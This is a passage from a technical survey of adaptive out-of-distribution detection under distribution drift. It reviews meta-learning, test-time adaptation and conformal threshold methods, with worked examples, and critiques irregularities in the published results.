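The reply is stronger for failure detection, but MOL does badly at that too. It misreads 644 of every 1,000 digits, and a threshold that accepts 95% of digits flags only 50 of every 1,000. Even if all 50 are misread, at least 62% of the accepted digits have the wrong label.

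### The trade between detection and accuracy

Wu and colleagues removed parts of MOL and changed when L_ood enters training. These are the results on the rotated digits, in per cent.

| Version of MOL | FPR95, letters | FPR95, photographs | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without L_ood | 34.9 | 12.2 | 34.2 |
| Without L_qry | 35.1 | 14.3 | 32.2 |
| L_ood from one-third of training | 7.4 | 5.6 | 28.7 |
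| L_ood from halfway | 10.4 | 8.7 | 30.1 |
| L_ood from two-thirds (main results) | 13.9 | 9.2 | 35.6 |
| L_ood from four-fifths | 15.5 | 16.3 | 35.9 |

Virtual outliers and the smoothness term L_qry both help, especially with letters, which look more like digits than photographs do. Introducing the virtual outliers earlier improves detection but makes the classifier less accurate. Wu and colleagues chose a starting point of two-thirds and call the better detection from starting earlier "good but meaningless" because accuracy is lower.

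That judgement depends on the target. With the earliest start, MOL's average FPR95 is 6.5% and its accuracy is 28.7%, so it beats frozen Gram on both. For someone who mainly wants to find new classes, this version is better than the one in the main results.

The weight λ must be chosen just as carefully. On the digits, raising it from 0.015 to 0.1 reduced the AUROC from 97.7% to 47.1%, which is worse than guessing, yet Wu and colleagues used 0.1 for both photograph collections. They tested the effect of these settings on the same OOD sets as in the main results. A builder who has no OOD images could not tell that λ was too high.

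The ablations also leave out a version without the outer loop, in which a network would train on the same shifted images and virtual outliers in the ordinary way, then adapt with the same inner updates. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of MOL's advantage comes from meta-learning.

Later theory takes a different view of the trade. Sekeh and Zhang (2026), in *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer*, studied a network that keeps updating as conditions change. Let L_ce(x′) be the classification loss on a shifted ID input x′ and E(x) = −s(x) the energy of an OOD input x. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, they assume that, on average over x′,

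∇L_ce(x′) · ∇E(x) ≤ −ρ ‖∇E(x)‖

for some positive ρ. They call this "gradient conflict" and describe it as a tension between accuracy and detection, but the inequality means the opposite. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction −∇L_ce, so a small step that lowers the classification loss raises the energy of OOD inputs. High energy is what a detector needs from them, so accuracy and detection improve together. Their proof uses the assumption in this way, to show that an update which reduces misses also reduces future classification errors.

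MOL's ablation suggests that such agreement is not guaranteed, since starting earlier reduced both misses and accuracy. The ablation tests this only indirectly, because it changes a whole training schedule rather than a single update.

A simpler result from Sekeh and Zhang, useful for testing any adaptive model, splits the change in a model's error from one step to the next into an effect of the drift and an effect of the update. Suppose the error is 30% at one step. Under the next step's conditions, the old model has an error of 40% and the updated model 34%. The drift added 10 points and the update removed 6. Comparing only the 30% and the 34% would wrongly suggest that the update increased the error.

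### A stream that begins with a jump

The rotated digits are meant to represent continuous drift, but MOL trains on rotations up to 60° and its test starts at 120°, a gap ten times the 6° between later steps. The test therefore shows whether MOL can adapt to a distant condition and then follow small changes, but not how well it would have followed the digits from 60° onward, which is the situation the problem definition describes.

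Rotation can also make one digit look like another. A 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9, and the test goes up to 174°, but the correct label remains 6. P(Y | X) therefore changes, so this is not a pure covariate shift. A classifier can label such digits correctly only if it accounts for how far the images have been rotated, and the known-ID samples may not be enough for it to learn this. If 6s and 9s are equally common, MMD cannot distinguish a network that classifies them correctly from one that swaps them. Swapping every 6 and 9 would limit accuracy to at most about 80%, even if the network classified all other digits correctly.

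Other digits become easier near the end, because 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down. This probably helps explain why the frozen classifier's accuracy rises from 20% at 120° to 30% at the last step, even though the digits are rotated further.

### Who certifies the samples

In practice, the most important assumption is that all 100 samples are ID. A system that took its next 100 inputs would rarely satisfy it. If inputs are independent and 1% are OOD, all 100 are ID only 37% of the time. If 10% are OOD, this happens about once in 38,000 attempts.

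A few errors could do considerable harm, because L_ood pushes hardest on the samples with the lowest scores. For a sample taken to be ID, the strength of the push is 1/(1 + exp(s)), which is 0.95 at a score s of −3 and 0.05 at a score of 3. If five OOD inputs with scores of −3 were mixed in with 95 ID inputs with scores of 3, the five would together receive a slightly stronger push than the 95, so the update would mostly train the detector to accept OOD inputs.

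The detector cannot safely confirm for itself which samples are in-distribution. If it keeps only the inputs it already accepts, it discards those that have changed most, which are the ones it needs. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proves that no method can solve this problem from unlabelled data alone. The same unlabelled stream can arise when valid inputs drift or when they stay the same and OOD inputs arrive that resemble unusual valid ones. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, which a known-ID sample supplies.

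If a person has to look at each image, adding class labels may take little extra work, since someone who checks that an image shows a digit can usually also say which digit it is. Ten steps would then give 1,000 labelled images, enough to fine-tune the classifier directly and to estimate its accuracy. Wu and colleagues did not test this option, which would be a natural baseline. Another baseline would be to train a new model on data from the new condition. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) found that meta-learning helped most when data were scarce or the shift was strong, but that training from scratch remained a strong alternative when the new data were very different.

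Certifying samples as in-distribution without labelling their classes makes more sense when the setting guarantees that inputs are valid. For instance, a factory may know that a machine is running normally in a new location but have no examples of its faults there. Holly, Bierweiler and colleagues (2025), in *One-Class Domain Adaptation via Meta-Learning*, adapted fault classifiers in this situation using only a few examples of normal operation.

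They modified MAML, a well-known meta-learning algorithm. With parameters θ, step size α and loss L_S on the few adaptation samples, its inner update is

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_S(θ)

The outer loop then improves L_Q(θ′), the loss on a separate set. Holly and colleagues put only normal examples in the first set and equal numbers from every class in the second. For small α, the outer loop approximately minimises

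L_Q(θ) − α ∇L_Q(θ) · ∇L_S(θ)

The last term favours parameters for which the two gradients point the same way, so that a step on normal examples also improves the classification of faults. This worked better than MAML with its usual balanced samples, both on coloured and rotated digits and on vibration data from pumps. But the classifier only recognises known faults, and the work does not test whether it could flag an unknown one.

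Samples from such a setting may all be in-distribution but still unrepresentative. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, and even a random sample of 100 images misses about 37 of them on average, yet L_d is still meant to match the outputs for the whole training set.

More known-ID data does not always improve detection either. Balachandran tested detectors that store examples of ID data, in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Adding thousands of truly ID points to the store changed the AUROC by less than half a percentage point. MOL instead uses its samples to retrain the last layers of the network, so this result doesn't contradict its gains. The result does suggest that how a method uses its samples matters more than their number.

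### Irregularities in the published tables

The paper's main and supplementary tables contain several results that cannot all be right.

| Irregularity | What it affects |
|---|---|
| MOL's AUROC for rotated letters is 96.5% in the main results but 97.9% in a test of different rotation sequences | The supplement gives 97.9% as the AUPR, so this figure is probably in the wrong column. The claim that AUROC is stable across sequences may really concern AUPR |
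| Four FPR95 values for the adapted VOS detector on CIFAR-100 are above 100%, which is impossible | The VOS baseline. It was already among the weakest, so MOL's rank is unlikely to change |
| Frozen ODIN's AUROC on corrupted photographs is exactly 100% minus the softmax baseline's at every step | The ODIN baseline, whose scores probably have the wrong sign. Reversing them would make it equal to the softmax baseline |
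| Frozen Mahalanobis has an AUROC of 61.2% on rotated letters in the main results and 88.7% in the supplement | The Mahalanobis baseline, which may be much stronger than the main results suggest |
| On CIFAR-100, MOL's FPR95 for one OOD set is exactly 1.00 point above that for the other at nine of the ten steps, and its AUPR is exactly 3.00 points lower at the same nine | MOL's own detection results on CIFAR-100. Separate measurements would almost never differ so regularly |

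The last irregularity is the most serious, and the CIFAR-100 detection results need an independent rerun before anyone relies on them. None of the five irregularities directly affects the comparison between MOL and adapted LogitNorm on CIFAR-10, but the step-by-step tables leave out LogitNorm, so readers cannot check its average.

The printed formula for virtual outliers also lacks the factor of −1/2 in the Gaussian's exponent. Anyone who implemented it literally would select points near the centre of a class instead of its edge.

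The main results have no error margins. Only the rotated-digits test was repeated, over ten randomly chosen sequences of rotations. In those runs, MOL's FPR95 was 13.6% ± 0.8 for letters and 9.6% ± 0.7 for photographs, and its accuracy was 36.7% ± 1.4. MOL's lead of 0.2 AUROC points over frozen Gram is therefore too small to mean much, but Gram's lower average FPR95 appears to be a real difference.

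### What later methods ask for

Later work also tries to detect new classes while conditions change, but gives the detector different information. *MADOD* (2024) also uses meta-learning and needs no outside OOD images, but it is designed for new domains in general rather than a sequence of small changes. T-QPM, the detector tested on dated photographs, needs more information than MOL because it requires current ID images with class labels at every step.

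*Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled ID images and "wild" data, a mixture of ordinary ID images, covariate-shifted images and new classes. It trains the network to give valid images low energy and new classes high energy, and adds a penalty if the network's confidence on ID or covariate-shifted images drifts in an unwanted direction between steps. On two collections of dated images, the paper reports better accuracy on corrupted images and more reliable detection than with SCONE, the same method without the penalty. On a sequence of unrelated datasets, the two performed about equally well, which is plausible because such a sequence has no gradual change for the penalty to smooth.

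The published training procedure loads the ID, covariate-shifted and new-class images as separate sets, and its penalty uses only the first two. The tester in an experiment already knows which images belong to which set, but in deployment someone would have to sort them or the system would have to guess. Wild data may therefore be harder to use than known-ID samples, even though it sounds easier to collect.

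DART, the adaptive method of Lee and colleagues, needs neither certified samples nor the training set after deployment. Their results don't show whether certification is worth the effort, because they did not compare DART with MOL. They also used different OOD sets and only the most severe corruptions, and half of every batch in their main tests was OOD. A fair comparison would require running both methods on the same stream and counting the hours people spend certifying samples for MOL.

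## Adapting from unlabelled inputs as they arrive

Some systems receive far more inputs than people have time to certify. Unlike MOL, the methods in this section learn from incoming inputs without needing anyone to certify them. Lu and colleagues call them test-time methods to distinguish them from post-hoc detectors, which don't learn from the inputs they score.

A test-time detector guesses whether each input is ID or OOD, then trains on these guesses, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. This lets it learn from real examples of current OOD inputs, which virtual outliers can only imitate. However, a wrong guess can cause more errors later. After training on an OOD input labelled ID, the detector may accept similar inputs, and after training on a valid input labelled OOD, it may flag similar valid ones. No rule for guessing can remove this risk, because unlabelled data alone are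 not enough to determine which inputs are OOD.

### Updating the network's weights

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *AUTO*, described an early method that retrains part of the classifier during use. Before deployment, AUTO computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores of the training images, and sets two limits:

m_in = μ + k₁σ and m_out = μ − k₂σ

It also stores one training image per class as an ID memory and keeps a frozen copy of the network. It then handles each input as follows.

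1. If the score is above m_in, AUTO treats the input as ID and puts it in the memory, replacing the stored image of the class that the network predicts.
2. If the score is between the limits, AUTO learns nothing from the input.
3. If the score is below m_out, AUTO treats the input as OOD and takes two training steps that reduce L_id + L_ood + 0.1 L_sc.
4. After learning from an OOD guess with score s, AUTO replaces m_out with (M · m_out + s) / (M + 1), where M is the number of earlier OOD guesses.

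L_ood is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability for the supposed OOD input. L_id is the ordinary classification loss on the ID memory. L_sc is meant to limit forgetting. If the updated network and the frozen copy predict different classes for the input, L_sc is the probability of the newly predicted class minus that of the old one, plus 0.2. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, it is 0.4. Step 4 lowers m_out over time because learning from outliers tends to lower the scores of all inputs.

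For a CIFAR-100 classifier scored by its maximum softmax probability, μ was 0.998 and σ was 0.011. With k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 3, m_out starts at 0.964. But μ and σ were computed from images the network had already trained on, and it classifies only 77.5% of new images correctly, so it is probably less than 96.4% confident about many valid new images. AUTO would at first treat those as OOD. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that early guesses can be wrong in this way, and added L_sc for that reason.

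They tested the parts of the loss separately on CIFAR-100. These are percentages.

| What AUTO minimises | FPR95 | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen network) | 83.5 | 77.5 |
| L_id | 79.9 | 77.5 |
| L_ood | 60.3 | 65.9 |
| L_id + L_ood | 12.5 | 77.6 |
| L_id + L_ood + L_sc | 11.9 | 77.9 |

Learning from outliers alone lowered accuracy by almost 12 points, an example of catastrophic forgetting. A memory of only 100 images prevented this. It also greatly improved detection, probably because a network trained only to lower its confidence also becomes less confident on valid images. L_sc added little, and the choice of which weights to update mattered more. AUTO updates only the last block of layers. Updating the whole network instead gave an accuracy of 64.6% and an FPR95 of 35.5%.

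### Updating only a memory

A detector can also adapt by storing features from the stream, without changing the network. The classifier's predictions then stay the same, so forgetting cannot reduce its accuracy.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, extended the nearest-neighbour score in this way. Their method, AdaODD, starts with the scaled training features, each with a weight of 1. The score of a new feature vector z is

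s(x) = −(1/k) Σ wᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖

where the sum runs over the k nearest stored vectors zᵢ and wᵢ are their weights. The threshold λ is negative. After scoring an input, AdaODD updates its memory:

1. If s(x) < γλ, it stores z as OOD, with weight κ.
2. If s(x) > λ/γ, it stores z as ID, with weight 1.
3. Otherwise, it stores nothing.

The margin γ, which is at least 1, keeps AdaODD from storing doubtful inputs. With λ = −1 and γ = 1.5, AdaODD stores inputs scoring below −1.5 as OOD and those scoring above −0.67 as ID.

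An example adapted from the paper shows why OOD entries need a larger weight. Suppose k = 1 and an OOD input lies 1.41 from the nearest training feature, so it scores −1.41 and AdaODD flags it. If the memory then gains an OOD entry 0.71 away with a weight of 1, the input's score rises to −0.71 and AdaODD accepts it. With a weight of κ = 5, the score is −3.54 and AdaODD flags it.

The formula still fails for near-copies. An OOD input only 0.1 from that entry would score −0.5, so AdaODD would accept it and store it as ID. Using more neighbours makes this less likely, but a fixed camera could soon fill the memory with near-identical frames.

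*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps ID and OOD examples in separate stores. Before deployment, it takes four random crops of each training image and keeps the one that the network classifies most confidently. For each class, it then stores the features of the most confident half of these crops. It uses low-confidence crops as artificial outliers, placing some in a small permanent bank and others in a queue.

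1. It computes s_in, the K-th highest cosine similarity between the input and the stored ID features. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.
2. If the queue has room, OODD adds the input. If the queue is full, the input replaces the entry with the highest s_in, provided its own s_in is lower.
3. It finds the input's fifth-highest similarity to the queue and bank together, and subtracts this from s_in to get the final score.

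Suppose a valid image has an s_in of 0.80 and an OOD image has an s_in of 0.75. These are too close to separate reliably. If their similarities to the OOD examples are 0.40 and 0.90, their final scores are 0.40 and −0.15. The ID store never changes, so past guesses cannot change an input's s_in. However, once the queue is full, its entries determine how low a new input's s_in must be for it to enter.

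Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, applied the idea to CLIP. TINS starts with 2,000 negative labels from a dictionary and, for each ID class, the mean feature of 16 images, called its prototype. For each input it does the following:

1. It scores the image against the ID names and all current negative labels. If the score is 0.3 or more, TINS learns nothing from the image.
2. Otherwise, it learns an artificial word whose text feature t is close to the image feature v but far from the prototypes μ_c. It does this by reducing 1 − cos(t, v) + 0.3 × the average of (1 + cos(t, μ_c)) over the classes.
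3. It rejects t if t is at least as similar to any class's prototype as that class's own name is.
4. It adds t to a bank of up to 2,000 learned labels. Once the bank is full, the label most similar to the prototypes moves to a buffer, which does not affect scores.
5. When the buffer also reaches 2,000 labels, TINS combines the half least similar to the prototypes with the bank, draws a new bank of 2,000 at random, and empties the buffer.
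6. It scores the image again with the updated bank.

In step 2, suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.9 to the image and 0.5 to the average prototype, while another has 0.8 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.55 and 0.53, so TINS selects the second, although it matches the image less closely. Step 6 can reinforce a mistake, because a valid image that scores below 0.3 is then compared with a negative label learned from that same image. The extra learning also slows TINS down, from 263 images per second with no training iterations to 105 with 40 per label.

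### Tests in which the OOD data change

Yang and colleagues tested OODD with CIFAR-100 as ID data and three OOD sets in succession, without clearing the queue between them. Average FPR95 fell from 55.3% without OODD to between 35.9% and 37.9%, depending on the order. Their three orders put each set in each position once, so the results can be arranged by position:

| OOD set | Without OODD | First | Second | Third |
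|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 53.6 | 35.3 | 42.4 | 45.4 |
| Places365 | 60.7 | 50.6 | 53.6 | 58.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 51.8 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 18.7 |
| Average | 55.3 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 40.9 |

Every OOD set was easiest to detect when it came first. When Places365 came third, OODD improved FPR95 by only 2 points. A likely cause is that the queue keeps the inputs least similar to the ID data, however old they are. If the first OOD set is very different from the ID data, later OOD inputs that are closer to the ID data cannot replace the ones already in the queue.

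TINS includes its buffer to deal with this problem. With ImageNet as ID data and OOD images arriving in the order iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures, the buffer lowered average FPR95 from 14.4% to 10.2%. For Textures alone, it lowered FPR95 from 37.2% to 22.8%, compared with about 10% when Textures came first. Over four orders, the buffer lowered the average from 14.1% to 9.6%. TINS averaged 6.7% when each OOD set was tested separately, so the buffer removed about 60% of the average increase caused by testing them in sequence. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose the score limit of 0.3 and the weight on the prototypes using the same four OOD sets.

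Earlier OOD data can also help. AdaODD's FPR95 on Textures was 15.8% when Textures came alone and 3.8% after SVHN, LSUN and iSUN. However, Zhang and colleagues normally set the threshold first and then ran a stream of only OOD images, which favours a method that becomes more likely to flag any image. To check for this, they ran the ID images through the adapted detector again. On ImageNet, where AdaODD cut average FPR95 from 54% to 16%, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 6.9%. They do not report this check for the sequence ending in Textures. In a separate test, they mixed ID images into the stream and FPR95 on Textures was 15.0%, so the gain from adaptation does not depend on an all-OOD stream.

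For AUTO, earlier OOD data made almost no difference. Its FPR95 on Places365 was 51.8% after another OOD set and 52.4% without one.

In all these sequences, the ID images come from the same fixed test set. The tests therefore measure how well a detector adapts to new kinds of OOD input when ID inputs do not drift. Without that drift, a low score is a more reliable sign that an input is OOD.

### How wrong guesses spread

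Contamination can build up even when nothing drifts. Suppose, for example, that each input has a single feature. Valid inputs lie between 0 and 10, and the memory initially covers that range. The detector accepts an input if it lies within 1 of a stored point. At every step, 20 OOD inputs arrive, at 10.5, 11, 11.5 and so on up to 20.

At step 1, the detector wrongly accepts the inputs at 10.5 and 11, a miss rate of 10%. If it stores both as ID, its memory reaches 11. At step 2 it therefore accepts every input up to 12, including four of the 20 OOD inputs. The table compares this rule with a frozen memory and two more cautious rules.

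| Step | Frozen memory | Store every accepted input | Store only if within 0.5 of the current memory | Store only if within 1 of the original memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

A margin slows the spread but does not stop it, because each stored error makes the next one look normal. Judging new entries by the original memory limits the damage, but this memory could not adapt to valid inputs that drifted beyond 11.

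AdaODD uses a margin, but its errors can still spread because its current memory determines what it stores next. Errors can also spread in TINS, which uses its current negative labels to choose which images to learn from. OODD instead ranks candidates for its OOD queue by their similarity to the original ID store, which wrong guesses cannot change.

In TINS, the number of stored negative labels can cause errors even if each label is harmless, because every negative label adds to the denominator of the usual CLIP score. Suppose a valid image has a similarity of 1 to the ID names, and each of 2,000 negative labels contributes 0.001. The score is 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33, so TINS would learn nothing from the image. If 2,000 more labels are added that match the image no better, the score falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and TINS would treat the image as OOD. To avoid this, TINS randomly divides the labels into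 groups, scores the image against each group using the average similarity instead of the sum, and averages the scores.

When Yang and colleagues removed the grouping, the buffer and the terms that keep labels away from the prototypes, FPR95 rose to 44.3%, compared with 25.4% for NegLabel, whose list is fixed. Grouping with random assignment lowered FPR95 to 9.9%, and adding separation from the prototypes lowered it further to 6.7%.

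Zhang and colleagues report an even clearer failure with a score that compares an input's distances to ID and OOD neighbours. With genuine OOD examples, taken from 10% of the test set, its average AUROC was 99.8%. When the detector had to choose the OOD examples itself, AUROC fell to 1.8%, meaning that it rated almost every OOD input as more likely to be valid than almost every valid one. They attribute this to the OOD memory being empty at the start and to the wrong guesses that followed.

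### When OOD inputs are rare or dominant

The accuracy of the guesses depends on the OOD share, for the same reason that precision does. Suppose a filter selects 60% of OOD inputs and 10% of valid ones as OOD examples for the detector to learn from. If half the inputs are OOD, 86% of the selections are correct. With the same filter, only 40% are correct at an OOD share of 10%, and about 6% at a share of 1%, so the detector learns mostly from valid inputs mislabelled as OOD.

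Results for AUTO on CIFAR-100 show how much the share can matter. These are FPR95 figures in per cent.

| OOD share of the stream | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 78.6 | 81.5 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 77.8 |
| 30% | 23.1 | 52.9 |
| 50% | 19.1 | 47.5 |
| 70% | 16.5 | 46.3 |
| 90% | 23.5 | 42.1 |

At a 10% share, AUTO did little better than the frozen network on Places365. At 90%, its results on Textures became worse again, and Yang and colleagues suggest that OOD images had entered the ID memory. A supplementary table gives an average FPR95 of 13.1% over six OOD sets at the 10% share. With the values above for Textures and Places365, the average would be at least 20%, so either the tests used different scores or one of the figures is wrong.

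TINS coped better. With SUN as the OOD data, its FPR95 rose from 2.5% when half the images were OOD to 12.2% when one in 51 was, still below the 20.5% for the fixed labels. But this test used 10,000 OOD images at every ratio and changed only the number of ID images, so it shows how TINS handles more chances of contamination, but not how it learns from a few OOD examples.

A trial of OODD comes closer to that situation, with 100 OOD images among 10,000 ID images. AUROC fluctuated more over the first few batches when the queue started without artificial outliers, but later settled. OODD's usual queue for ImageNet holds 2,048 entries, so at least 1,948 entries in a full queue would not be those OOD images. Yang and colleagues also found that very long queues reduce the benefit because they fill with ID data. The best length therefore depends on how many OOD inputs will arrive, which the builder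 usually does not know.

### When the valid inputs drift too

Drift in valid inputs can make AUTO rate them as more likely to be OOD than inputs that really are OOD. When Yang and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-100 test images with corrupted versions and kept Places365 as the OOD set, AUTO's AUROC was 3.2% and its FPR95 was 100%, while the frozen softmax baseline had an AUROC of 54.3%. AUTO had evidently learned to treat the corrupted photographs as OOD, and in a separate test it distinguished them from clean ones with an AUROC of 98.7%. It therefore detected the change in the images very well but failed completely at detecting new classes.

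Zhang and colleagues found that adding noise to CIFAR-10 images had almost no effect on AdaODD, whose FPR95 on Textures stayed between 15.6% and 15.8%. However, they tried only one type of corruption and did not report how often the detector flagged noisy valid images at its original threshold.

In open-set test-time adaptation, the classifier must adapt to shifted images of known classes while the detector rejects images of unknown classes with the same shift. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* why ordinary adaptation can harm detection.

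A common method called TENT adapts a classifier by minimising the entropy of its predictions, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. Ignoring any constant term, the logit of class i is

fᵢ(x) = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖φ(x)‖ cos θᵢ

where wᵢ is the class's weight vector and θᵢ is the angle between it and the feature vector φ(x). TENT keeps wᵢ fixed. It can therefore make the network more confident either by turning the feature vector towards a class or by lengthening it, and Zhao and colleagues found that it mainly lengthens it.

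In a two-class example, each class has a weight vector of length 1. A valid image's feature vector has cosines of 0.8 and 0.5 with them, and an OOD image's has cosines of 0.6 and 0.5. If both feature vectors have length 5, the top probabilities are 82% for the valid image and 62% for the OOD image. At length 30, they are almost 100% and 95%. Lengthening the feature vectors makes the network more confident about both images, even though the cosines have not changed.

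Lengthening every feature vector equally would not change how inputs rank by largest logit, so it does not fully explain a fall in AUROC. But feature length often helps detection because valid inputs tend to have longer vectors than OOD inputs. TENT trains the network to be confident about every input, including OOD ones, so this difference in length can disappear.

Earlier remedies guess which inputs are OOD, then update the network to maximise the entropy of its predictions on those inputs and minimise it on the rest. A wrong guess therefore raises entropy on an ID input or lowers it on an OOD one. In a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, Zhao and colleagues used the true ID and OOD labels to find the best possible entropy threshold. It still mislabelled 24% of images on CIFAR-10 and 33% on ImageNet, both with severe corruptions.

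Their own method, ROSETTA, still minimises entropy for likely ID inputs but replaces entropy maximisation with two losses. The angular loss, 1 − cos(φ(x), prototype), turns the feature vector φ(x) of each likely ID input towards the prototype of its predicted class. Lengthening the vector does not reduce this loss. The norm loss is the sum of the absolute feature values of likely OOD inputs, so reducing it shortens their feature vectors. ROSETTA updates only the network's normalisation layers and slowly moves the prototypes as new inputs arrive.

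In the main tests, half of each batch is OOD, and both halves have the same type of corruption. UniEnt+ is one of the earlier methods that also maximise entropy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 81.7 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 28.2 | 49.6 | 94.7 |
| TENT | 79.4 | 65.4 | 95.9 | 45.8 | 51.3 | 96.5 |
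| TENT with UniEnt+ | 84.0 | 93.2 | 32.7 | 46.9 | 55.9 | 95.1 |
| TENT with ROSETTA | 84.3 | 93.8 | 29.9 | 48.0 | 57.4 | 95.1 |

On CIFAR-10, ROSETTA and UniEnt+ both more than reversed the damage done by TENT, and the difference between them was small. With OSTTA as the base method instead of TENT, UniEnt+ had the lower FPR95 (11.6%, against 19.0% for ROSETTA). On ImageNet, adaptation made the classifier much more accurate but barely improved detection. For comparison, a detector that flagged 5% of inputs at random would have an FPR95 of 95%.

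The two aims still conflict to some extent. Adding the norm loss on CIFAR-10 cut FPR95 from 65.7% to 29.9%, but lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 84.3%. The loss also assumes that valid images have longer feature vectors than OOD ones, which is not always true. On Tiny ImageNet, feature length gave an AUROC of only 48% under the first corruption, so shifted valid images tended to have slightly shorter vectors than OOD ones.

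When the stream contained no OOD images, ROSETTA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.0%, compared with 85.9% for plain TENT. On ImageNet, ROSETTA reached 47.0%, TENT 45.9% and UniEnt+ only 40.0%, because maximising entropy reduces accuracy on valid images when there is nothing to reject. The lowest nonzero OOD share that Zhao and colleagues tested was one in six, so their results do not show how ROSETTA would work at 1%.

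### Recognising and limiting the failures

The probe set from the test-stream design makes most of these failures visible.

| Failure | Sign | Known safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reinforce themselves | An error rate keeps rising during a period without drift | Choose what to learn from with a fixed score; leave a margin; reject negative labels that resemble known classes |
| The classifier forgets known classes | Accuracy falls on the original ID images | Replay stored ID images; penalise disagreement with the original network; update few layers, or only a memory |
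| The memory is stuck on old OOD inputs | The same OOD set has a higher miss rate when it comes later | Limit the memory's size and refresh it partly at random, as TINS does |
| OOD inputs are rare | The advantage over the frozen detector shrinks, and more of the inputs stored as OOD are valid | Start with artificial outliers; keep the OOD memory short; use updates that do little harm when no OOD inputs arrive |
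| OOD inputs dominate | OOD inputs appear in the ID memory, and the miss rate or classification errors rise | Use a fixed ID memory |
| The detector learns to reject drifting valid inputs | False alarms rise, or AUROC falls well below 50% | Use known-ID samples; test with drifting ID data before deployment |

Some safeguards have drawbacks. Replacing AUTO's changing ID memory with fixed class prototypes raised accuracy from 77.2% to 78.3% when half the inputs were OOD, but fixed prototypes cannot represent valid inputs whose appearance has changed. CoTTA, another adaptation method, randomly restores some weights to their original values, which limits forgetting but can undo useful learning.

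Engineers can keep a set of labelled ID images from before deployment and regularly run the current network on them. This will reveal forgetting, but not a rising miss rate, because the set contains no OOD inputs. It also will not reveal false alarms on valid inputs that look different from the old ones.

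## Setting the threshold from few samples and knowing what it guarantees

Recalibration changes only the threshold, not the network or the score, so it cannot make the classifier forget anything. A small set of known-ID samples is enough to provably limit false alarms, but limiting misses also requires an assumption about the OOD inputs.

### The conformal threshold

Suppose a builder scores n known-ID samples from the current distribution and flags every new input that scores below the k-th lowest of them. If the next input is also ID, its score and the n old ones are n + 1 draws from the same distribution, so the new score is equally likely to take any place in their ranking. The detector flags it when it takes one of the k lowest places, which gives

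expected false-alarm rate = k / (n + 1)

The argument works for any score, good or bad. It assumes that no two scores are equal and that the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

Methods that rank a new case among earlier ones in this way are called conformal. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same rule as a p-value:

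p(x) = (1 + number of samples scoring no higher than x) / (n + 1)

Flagging inputs with a p-value of at most 5% is the same as using the largest k for which k/(n + 1) is at most 5%. With 100 samples, k is 5 and the expected rate is 4.95%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the detector flags nothing at a 5% rate with fewer than 19 samples, or at a 1% rate with fewer than 99.

The formula gives the average false-alarm rate over many builders, each with their own random sample. A single builder has only one sample, and the threshold set from it can have a higher or lower rate. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that this realised rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

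| Known-ID samples | k | Expected false-alarm rate | 95% range of the realised rate | Chance that it exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 5.0% | 0.1% to 17.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 1.6% to 9.9% | 44% |
| 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 3.7% to 6.4% | 48% |

A builder who needs to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is below 5% can therefore use k = 2 with 100 samples, or k = 1 with as few as 59. But lowering the false-alarm rate makes the detector miss more OOD inputs. In the earlier example, where ID scores follow N(2, 1) and OOD scores follow N(0, 1), lowering it from 5% to 2% raises the miss rate from 36% to 52%.

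These figures also assume that the builder fixes k before looking at the scores. Bates and colleagues derive a limit that holds for all thresholds at once, so a builder can compare several before choosing one. With 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

Conformal p-values can also limit the share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure takes a batch of m inputs and a tolerated share q of wrong flags. It finds the largest r for which at least r inputs have p-values of at most rq/m, and flags those inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of wrong flags stays below q, again on average over samples.

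With few known-ID samples, this procedure is powerless to detect rare OOD inputs. For example, in a batch of 1,000 inputs with 10 OOD and q = 10%, 100 known-ID samples give a smallest possible p-value of 0.99%, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 inputs have that p-value. Even if all 10 OOD inputs do, only about 10 ID inputs will too, for a total of about 20. With 999 samples, the smallest p-value is 0.1%, and 10 inputs with that value are enough.

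### Samples that are not fresh or not valid

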